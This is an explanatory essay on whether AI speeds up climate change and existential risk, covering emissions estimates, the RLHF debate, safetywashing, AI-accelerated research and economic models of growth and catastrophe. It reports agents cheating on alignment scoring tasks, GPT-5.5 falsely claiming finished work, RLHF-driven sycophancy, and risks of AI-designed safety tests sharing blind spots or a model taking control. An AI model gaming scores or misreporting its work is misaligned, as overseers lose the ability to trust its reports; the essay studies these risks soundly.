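The power estimate also rests on an optimistic assumption. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings* gives a saving of 0.12 billion tonnes by 2035 if AI raises the use of renewables by 1%. Stern and colleagues' saving is 15 times as large, but it assumes an improvement of up to 20%. The saving per percentage point is therefore roughly the same in both estimates, which differ in how much improvement they assume AI can deliver.

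Stern and colleagues did not count rebound effects or AI's effects on high-emission industries such as oil. Their study shows that the possible savings are large, but it can't establish whether AI raises or lowers emissions overall. Alpine and colleagues count oil but leave out most of the possible advances in clean technology. Much of the disagreement comes from these choices.

The IEA's estimate of the savings is lower. It covers only existing uses of AI and assumes that companies overcome many of the barriers to adopting them. AI could then cut energy emissions by about 5% in 2035, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* puts this cut at 1.4 billion tonnes. In power systems, AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing transmission lines, which would help connect wind and solar farms. It could also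 save power plants $110 billion a year in fuel and other costs, but some of those plants burn coal or gas, and lower costs may keep them open longer.

The news site illuminem quotes the IEA as warning that the total effect "could be marginal" because nothing currently ensures wide adoption. The main obstacle energy companies report is a shortage of digital skills. Technology companies' own promises are even weaker evidence. *AI greenwashing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a German nonprofit checked claims about AI's climate benefits and found that 26% cited academic papers and 36% cited no evidence.

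### Data centers and faster growth

Data centers' electricity use is the best-measured part of AI's climate effect. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts it at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, and finds that consumption by AI-focused centers grew by 50%. These figures also include a lot of ordinary computing. The report projects 950 TWh for 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity.

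AI itself has had a large rebound effect. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but people have moved on to video generation and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. In the United States, where grid connections are slow, some developers plan to burn gas on site. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States.

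| Effect on emissions | Billion tonnes a year | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers in 2035 (IEA) | +0.35 | Projected growth in electricity use |
| Data centers in 2035 (Stern and colleagues) | +0.4 to +1.6 | Three scenarios for the spread of AI |
| Fossil and renewable productivity (Alpine and colleagues) | +0.47 to +1.8 | AI raises productivity in both |
| Existing uses of AI in 2035 (Allianz, citing the IEA) | −1.4 | Wide adoption |
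| Power, food and vehicles in 2035 (Stern and colleagues) | −3.2 to −5.4 | Wide adoption and better products |

The rows overlap and use different baselines, so they cannot simply be added up. They also leave out the energy people would use if AI made them richer, which the IEA estimates could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. In the same report, the IEA estimates that AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption by then if companies overcome the barriers to using it. On these figures, the added demand could cancel most or all of the savings.

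Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate and assume that climate policy stays weak. In their model, if AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, it adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100. If it brings something like a new industrial revolution, it adds 0.8°C. To cancel its own emissions, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the economy by about 28% in the first case and 90% in the second.

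With weak policy, the climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and a quarter in the second. With the model's best carbon tax, they cancel less than 4% in the first case and just over 1% in the second.

### Why timing matters

Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends mainly on the total emitted so far. Each trillion tonnes adds roughly 0.45°C. Avoiding a tonne of emissions in 2040 can make up for a tonne emitted in 2026, but the world is warmer in between, and some damage, such as melted ice, is very hard to undo.

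If AI added a billion tonnes of carbon emissions a year for ten years and then saved a billion tonnes a year, cumulative emissions would take twenty years to return to the level they would have reached without AI. If the savings started a year later, it would take twenty-two years, because there would be an extra billion tonnes to offset and the offsetting would start a year later. The savings may also shrink over time, because better grid management can't save much carbon once a country gets nearly all its power from clean sources.

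Sterman and Turliuk (2026) examine this delay in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Summarizing their work, MIT Sloan (2026) warns that later innovations will not undo the harm from the extra warming AI causes now.

Fossil fuel producers may well benefit from AI first. Oil and gas companies began using supercomputers decades ago, and by 2024 they operated 24 of the 500 fastest in the world. They can apply AI to wells they already own. Clean technology has more bottlenecks, since new solar and wind farms need permits and grid connections. New inventions take longer still. The IEA finds that a range of energy technologies, including solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, took more than 30 years on average to go from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach wide use.

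Shale gas worked in the reverse order, lowering emissions first and raising them later. Suppose its effect on US power-sector emissions shrank steadily from −4.5% in 2011 to zero in 2023, then grew steadily to +30% in 2100, and that emissions without the boom would have stayed level. The extra emissions would then cancel the early savings by about 2035. If clean power keeps getting cheaper faster than the model assumes, this will happen later or not at all.

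## AI research that makes models stronger and safer

A single AI company often does both the research that makes its models more capable and the research that makes them safer, whereas fossil and clean energy companies compete for customers. Much of the safety research concerns alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals people intend. Alignment makes a model more useful as well as safer, so it can be hard to say which kind of research produced an improvement. AI now speeds up both kinds, but perhaps not equally.

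### The dispute over human feedback

A language model is first trained to predict text, which teaches it to imitate all kinds of writing, including rude, false and dangerous writing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare the model's answers and choose the better ones. They train a second model to predict these choices, then use its scores to train the first model to give answers people would prefer.

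Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step toward aligning much more powerful systems. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, critics argued that RLHF had mainly made AI more profitable and so hastened the danger.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replies that it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems before implementing basic solutions. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other, use many of the same techniques as RLHF. Researchers can also study a model trained with RLHF to see whether the failures they predicted occur.

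He estimates that his own work sped up AI progress by a few days, or perhaps a few tenths of a percent over those years. He thinks that others would have developed RLHF anyway and that training models on good examples works nearly as well. He also doubts that a delay would have helped much, because he expects most effective safety work to happen when models are much closer to posing a risk.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, attributed about $10 billion of extra AI investment to ChatGPT, and at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano first called the $10 billion unreasonable, but largely accepted it when he realized that Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year. They still disagreed about how much closer ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI. Christiano estimated 1–4 weeks and Habryka 8–16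 weeks, partly because Habryka expected the new money to go more directly toward the most powerful systems. If RLHF was responsible for half of Habryka's estimate, it brought advanced AI 4–8 weeks closer.

Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he called it economically unviable. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it on examples instead of with RLHF. If the guess is right, training on examples was a poor substitute for RLHF, which would weaken Christiano's case.

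Much better safety research would be worth losing a few weeks, so whether RLHF did more good than harm depends on what it made possible. Christiano concedes that he expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, when they needed models about 100 times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have let others develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He also thinks the best argument that he did harm is that people worried about safety helped to train language models at all.

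### Whether safety tests measure capability

RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not the answers are true. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists sycophancy, or insincere agreement with the user, among the problems of larger models trained this way. Christiano himself warns against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. Safety tests have a similar problem, since a model's score may rise simply because the model is more capable.

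Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Safetywashing*. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability tests into a single capability score for each model, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was 71%. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the more capable model always scores as safer, and −1 means it always scores as less safe.

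| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
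| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability tests was 0.68. Around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability, so a company could train a larger model and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. But the bottom rows show that more capable models also tended to be more sycophantic and to contain more information that could help someone make a weapon.

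A high correlation suggests that capability research will improve a property anyway, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere even if the property is important. Comparing many models cannot show what a safety technique does to one model. Ren and colleagues recognize this but point out that researchers have often ignored the rule of holding the model constant. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed since.

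Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) held the model constant in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, and rejected any that made the model significantly worse on any of three capability tests. They still found methods that worked for all ten, so safety scores can improve without starting from a more capable model.

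This does not settle the dispute over RLHF, because the rule covers losses in capability but not gains in usefulness. A model is both safer and easier to sell if it invents fewer facts and ignores malicious instructions hidden in a document.

### A race between two kinds of research

Suppose capability research will produce a dangerous model in year 10, and safety research will discover in year 8 how to make it safe. People then need 1.5 years to test the solution, set up institutions to oversee its use, and pass laws that require it. The protection is in place in year 9.5, half a year before the dangerous model arrives.

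If both kinds of research go twice as fast, the safety result still comes first, in year 4, and the dangerous model arrives in year 5. But testing, institutions and law are a bottleneck, like adoption in the earlier example of a harmful technology, so the protection is not in place until year 5.5. If research goes s times as fast on both sides:

time to spare = (10 − 8)/s − 1.5

Any speed-up of more than about 1.33 times makes the protection late. When capability research is twice as fast, safety research must be about 2.3 times as fast to have everything ready by year 5.

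The result is different if safety research starts out behind. Suppose it would otherwise finish in year 12. Including the extra 1.5 years, people would be exposed for 3.5 years at the old pace and 2.5 years if both kinds of research went twice as fast. But a shorter exposure may not help much against a transition risk, such as a model taking control soon after a company builds it.

### How much AI speeds up capability research

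*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week examination of research at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, between August and October 2026. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

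Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence could help other developers go faster.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change, so the new forecasts share its uncertainty.

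Researchers must have sped up by much more than progress as a whole, because they are only one of the things that produce it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out by how much. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2–3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then:

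research speed = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

Doubling research speed with the same computing power therefore takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, but stresses that it is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

Other estimates from earlier in the year are lower:

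- In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff very unlikely.
- In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4–2 times as much value.
- A July note from METR (2026) started from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, total output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times, assuming that the new code is as good as the old.

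Models improved over those months, which could explain part of the difference, but people may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Controlled experiments would be more reliable, though METR (2026) had trouble running one because many developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI.

METR's doubling refers only to capability. Whether safety research has kept up is a separate question, and experiments with AI agents provide some evidence.

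### Safety research by AI agents

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on a small version of a future problem, how people could supervise models smarter than themselves. A weak model, standing in for people, trains a stronger one. The score is how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance the training closes, as a fraction. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong one could get 80% but gets 70% after this training, the score is 0.5.

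Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results, and scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. On tasks the agents had not worked on, their best method scored 0.94 in math but only 0.47 in coding. Anthropic also tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production system, and found no statistically significant improvement.

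Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak model. Anthropic caught these cases and disqualified them.

Chen and colleagues gave agents a wider range of problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For up to two days on each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

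The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck.

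In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The data raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten problems, so 60 hours of AI work may not be able to replace the rest of that training.

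The experiments suggest that AI can greatly speed up the search for a solution once people have a score they trust. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

### Why safety research may gain less

A capability researcher can usually train a model, test it and see whether it has improved. Safety researchers want to know what a model would do if it had a real chance to cause a disaster, but they cannot safely give it that chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that safety research therefore relies on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and on difficult judgments about what that evidence means. (Dave Chismon of the NCSC made a similar point about attackers in computer security, who get clearer signs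 of success than defenders do.)

Even when a test exists, it may be slow. An agent that needs half an hour per attempt can make 48 attempts a day. If a failure shows up only after a model has worked on its own for three days, the agent can make ten attempts a month. Chen and colleagues warn that these delays may make alignment improve more slowly than capability.

Running many slow tests at once would help, but it takes more computing power. In Cotra's formula, if AI multiplies everyone's labor by nine and the computing power for experiments stays the same, capability and safety research both go three times as fast. If a company then moves half of the safety team's computing power to capability work, safety research goes at only about 2.1 times its original speed.

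Some safety research needs little computing power, so it could gain more from AI than capability research does. If labor has a weight of 0.8 in the formula instead of 0.5, nine times the labor makes research almost six times as fast. Theoretical alignment research might fit this description, but it is also among the hardest work to check.

Safety research may also have to wait for stronger models. If Christiano is right that most of the effective work needs models close to posing a risk, researchers might be able to start it only two years before a dangerous model arrives. If all research went twice as fast, they would have one year, which is enough for the same amount of research but leaves half as long for testing and building institutions. This dependence on stronger models also gives companies a convenient argument that building them is itself good for safety. The argument is sometimes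 right, but only if the company uses the time to study those models.

### Whether AI can do the safety work in time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for using AI in safety research in two 2025 essays, *AI for AI safety* and *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He warned that if companies use AI to speed up capability research, safety research that depends on human labor will fall behind. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot," a period when AI can greatly strengthen safety work but cannot yet overpower the people using it. Agents could begin with experiments, which people can check fairly easily, and the results could help make later agents trustworthy enough for harder work. He also supports slowing capability research to make the sweet spot last longer. Anthropic similarly argues that automating alignment research would let that research keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

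Some evidence suggests that the sweet spot has begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The period could be short. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They think companies are not on track to align even the earlier systems that would replace the companies' own researchers. If they are right, agents may become good at the hardest safety problems only when there is little time left to use the results.

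The work could also fail without anyone noticing. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next one is safe. They argue that this could go wrong even if no model deliberately sabotages the research. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, or offer arguments that no person can follow. Current models already misreport their work. In tests with impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished.

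Evidence from several safety tests is also difficult to combine. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if copies of the same AI designed all three, the tests may share a blind spot, and the chance that they all miss the model could be close to one in ten.

Errors can also add up over generations. If each verdict has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that five in a row are right is about 77%. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here a company might learn of one only after it had released a dangerous model.

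Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by their agents, and none of these became a method they reported. But they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the problems had clear scores. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for work without clear scores, though neither is ready yet: train them on similar tasks that people can check, or break hard tasks into parts that people can check.

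Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, and without AI they might finish very little before the danger arrives. These are strong reasons to use AI to find flaws in models and develop fixes. They are weaker reasons to rely on AI to decide that a model is safe, because a persuasive but mistaken verdict could lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

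## Scientific and economic progress as a whole

Faster progress in every field at once would speed up medicine, weapons, clean power and AI, and make people richer. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether this would make a global catastrophe more or less likely. Most of them focus on existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss.

### Time spent in danger

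Faster progress can reduce state risk, which builds up the longer a dangerous period lasts, without reducing transition risk, which comes from making a particular change. Suppose the world faces a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year until some invention or political change removes the danger. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If progress goes twice as fast and the period lasts only 50 years, the total is about 4.9%. Suppose people will also introduce a technology that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, no matter when they introduce it. Faster progress leaves that risk at 10%.

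The total risk from both dangers is 18.6% at the old pace and 14.4% at the new one. But haste can make the introduction more dangerous, for instance if people test less. If haste raised the 10% risk to more than about 14%, going faster would do more harm than good.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. Slower development spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. A pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but models already in use remain dangerous. Either measure therefore helps only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. In Gan's example, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure borrowed from the AI Futures Project. A company that put all its computing power into safety research before following its original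 development path could cut this chance to 8%. That result assumes a minimum rate of progress in safety research, and nobody has measured the real rate.

### Why a richer society might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress usually lowers the total risk. In their first model, the danger each year depends only on the level of technology, and the chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe of its own making is:

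survival = exp(−X)

X is the cumulative risk, the sum of the yearly risk over the whole future. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.3% a year for 50 years, then practically zero. X is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, so the chance of survival is 82%. If everything happens twice as fast, each period lasts 25 years, X is 0.1, and the chance of survival is 90%. In year 30 the faster world faces a higher yearly risk because it has already entered the second period, but it is safe by year 50 instead of year 100. A world that stopped at the first stage would face a risk of 0.1% a year forever and have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

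If the danger never falls toward zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives sharp warnings even under fairly mild assumptions, in which the danger rises with the logarithm of consumption or levels off at a ceiling. The case for faster progress therefore depends on a safer period ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that hoping for one may seem naive if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, so they look to economics for a reason to expect it.

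In their second model, people can pay for safety. The yearly danger, δ, is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

- A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume.
- x is the share of A that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by monitoring for new diseases or banning a profitable but risky process.
- α is how strongly better technology raises the danger.
- β is how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. The model assumes that β is greater than both α and 1.
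- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger.

In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume twice as much, the danger doubles too. If they instead consume as much as before, x falls by half, and the danger becomes 2 × (1/2)^2, or half of what it was.

Richer people have more reason to choose safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have a better life to lose. Economists use γ to measure how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half if γ is 1, and to about 35% if γ is 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if γ is above 1, a government that sets policy optimally will eventually reduce the danger fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival. The danger rises at first and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve.

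The example starts in 1949 and sets the present danger at 0.1% a year. The danger peaks around 2050, and the chance of survival from now on is about 65%. A sudden leap ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

### When faster growth raises the risk

The result can change if the danger comes from introducing new technologies. Let the yearly danger be proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ. If the pace doubles and safety policy stays the same, the effect on total risk depends on ζ:

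| ζ | Yearly danger | Years spent | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.5 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 0.5 | × 2 |

Good policy makes faster growth safer. With the values in the main example, once a government has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief burst of growth lowers the total risk unless ζ is above 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula understates the cost of safety when many experiments happen at once. Some safety measures, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, can cover any number of experiments, while others, such as protective equipment, have to be bought for every laboratory.

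Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) concludes from this that slowing down usually increases the danger, but that follows only if the world is now growing more slowly than the safest rate. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that, at today's pace, state risk adds 0.10 to X and transition risk adds 0.05. The safest pace is then about 1.4 times today's. If the two amounts are swapped, the safest pace is about 0.7 times today's, and a slowdown would help.

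Governments may also respond badly. In another of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety improves on a fixed schedule however fast technology advances, so faster technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman raised the related objection that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear may not fade as they get richer.

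The assumed danger of 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, is also open to doubt. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 for a whole century. He attributes most of the coming century's risk to emerging technologies, above all AI. If nuclear war were the only danger of standing still, the total risk would take about 69,000 years to reach 50%. Stagnation would still end badly, but people would have a long time to escape it.

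### How much risk prosperity is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Using it for longer is worthwhile as long as:

v < g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. In the United States v is about 6, since Jones values a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. With g/δ at 10, people should use the AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. How long that takes depends on γ:

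| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and people should not use the AI at all.

Longer lives can justify more risk than greater wealth can. Jones's second model treats extinction as a one-time risk at the start. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because the benefit people get from consumption has an upper limit. But if AI brings 10% growth and also halves the ordinary death rate, the maximum acceptable risk rises to 29%. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would consider the first worse, which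 could lower all these maximum risks.

A high γ is a reason to stop in Jones's theory, because more wealth is not worth the risk of dying, but a reason to grow in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, because it makes a rich society willing to pay for safety. The conclusions differ because Jones assumes that the world without AI faces no existential risk and that nobody can pay to make AI safer. If AI would end an existential risk of 0.1% a year that would otherwise last a century, people could accept a one-time AI risk of up to 9.5% without lowering humanity's chance of surviving the century, whatever γ is.

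Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. A forum post that extends his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, considers pauses. In its corrected calculations from August 2025, some pauses are worthwhile.

### What a year of science is worth

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause eventually leaves people slightly poorer and less healthy. But it also delays what Clancy calls the time of perils, when small groups become able to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature.

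In the simplest version, a parent cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life, but exposes both descendants to one more year of danger. If d is the yearly chance of dying in the new kind of pandemic, science is worth having when:

2d < 0.125% + 0.261%

The break-even value of d is therefore about 0.19%, or 0.13–0.15% in Clancy's fuller models. For comparison, Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's people in 2021, so the new dangers would have to do more damage than that every year to reach break-even.

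For the actual danger, Clancy turns to a tournament in which up to 89 superforecasters, people with strong records in short-term prediction, exchanged arguments with 14 biosecurity experts. The two groups' forecasts imply very different risks:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of dying | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
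| Value of $1 spent on science, compared with giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 | 68 times | 48 times |
| How much the long-run future must be worth for a pause to be better, in years of present world welfare | 19,000–91,000 | 95–470 |

The third row excludes extinction, and by that measure science is well worth having whichever group is right. Without any time of perils, the value would be 69 times. Counting extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy everything that might have come later. If the experts are right, anyone who values the long-run future at more than about 470 years of present welfare should prefer the pause.

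Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are nearer the truth. Two arguments support this view, both reasonable but indirect. Participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to expect less risk. Those most worried about AI also gave higher odds of disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. But low estimates are not always the accurate ones. In the later survey on AI and biology, most participants expected AI to match expert virologists later than it did.

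Clancy then estimates a 50% chance that the danger still depends on new discoveries in basic biology, and a 50% chance that faster science would not also end the danger sooner. Multiplying 25% by 50% and 50% gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

Even a 6% chance could be enough to make a pause better. If extinction matters only in those cases, and science brings the same ordinary benefits in all cases, the long-run future would have to be worth 16 times as much as in the experts' column for a pause to be better, or about 1,500 to 7,600 years of present welfare. Many people hope humanity will last longer than that. But Clancy's figures also imply a 6% chance that the experts are right and faster science would shorten the dangerous period, and the gain in that case might be as large as the loss in the other case.

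Clancy does not attempt this sum, because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals. His model also assumes only a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply. If AI surpasses top experts within a few years, as some forecasters now expect, historical returns to science may be a poor guide to future ones.

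### Whether the end comes sooner too

Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, argues that the value of progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Imagine that quality of life is 1 this year, 2 next year and so on, and that humanity ends after year 10. Then move all progress ahead by one year:

| | Quality of life each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3 … 10 | 55 |
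| Progress comes a year sooner | 2, 3, 4 … 11 | 65 |
| Progress and the end both come a year sooner | 2, 3, 4 … 10 | 54 |

Faster progress would not change when an asteroid arrives, but it would probably bring forward a disaster caused by a new technology. So even if the transition risk stays at 10%, going faster is not quite neutral, because people would lose some years of life if the disaster happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly find that when catastrophe is certain, faster growth can shorten civilization's life expectancy.

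A small increase in the chance of survival could outweigh the lost year. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, moving ahead by one year raises that chance by about 0.065 percentage points. If survival would bring 10,000 good years, the increase is worth 6.5 years on average.

Defenders of progress could also reply that people alive now should count for more than those in the distant future. Ord finds this troubling and, in a passage quoted in *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies?*, compares it to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today."

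Paul Christiano made a similar case in a 2014 essay, *On Progress and Prosperity*. He accepts that progress has greatly improved people's lives, but expects the improvement to level off eventually. Reaching that level a little sooner would hardly matter to people millions of years from now. Whether humanity gets there at all matters much more to them, but general progress brings forward both the problems that could prevent it and the means of solving them. Faster progress does help against natural disasters, which do not speed up with it. But that benefit is small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year.

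### An argument for slower growth

In a 2013 post, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that growth could be harmful. (FAI stands for "friendly AI," meaning AI that is safe for humanity.) He thought that many people working in parallel could build a powerful AI, but that making one safe would take a longer series of insights, each depending on the one before. A richer world can hire more researchers, but that would speed up the safety work less.

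Suppose building the AI takes 1,000 researcher-years and making it safe takes 20 years, however many people help. With 50 researchers building it, both are finished in year 20. If economic growth funds 100 researchers instead, the AI is finished in year 10, when the safety work is half done.

The experiments with AI agents suggest that safety work can be divided effectively when its results can be clearly scored. Yudkowsky's argument applies better to the work of deciding what to measure and whether to trust the result.

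In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that rising living standards tend to make societies more tolerant and democratic. If so, growth could also make it easier for governments to agree on safety rules. Yudkowsky was asking whether a conscientious person should take opportunities to promote growth. He did not propose a campaign against it, since he expected one to have little effect and possibly to backfire.

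### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. As an example, he imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials, so that governments could not have stopped every murderous person from destroying a city.

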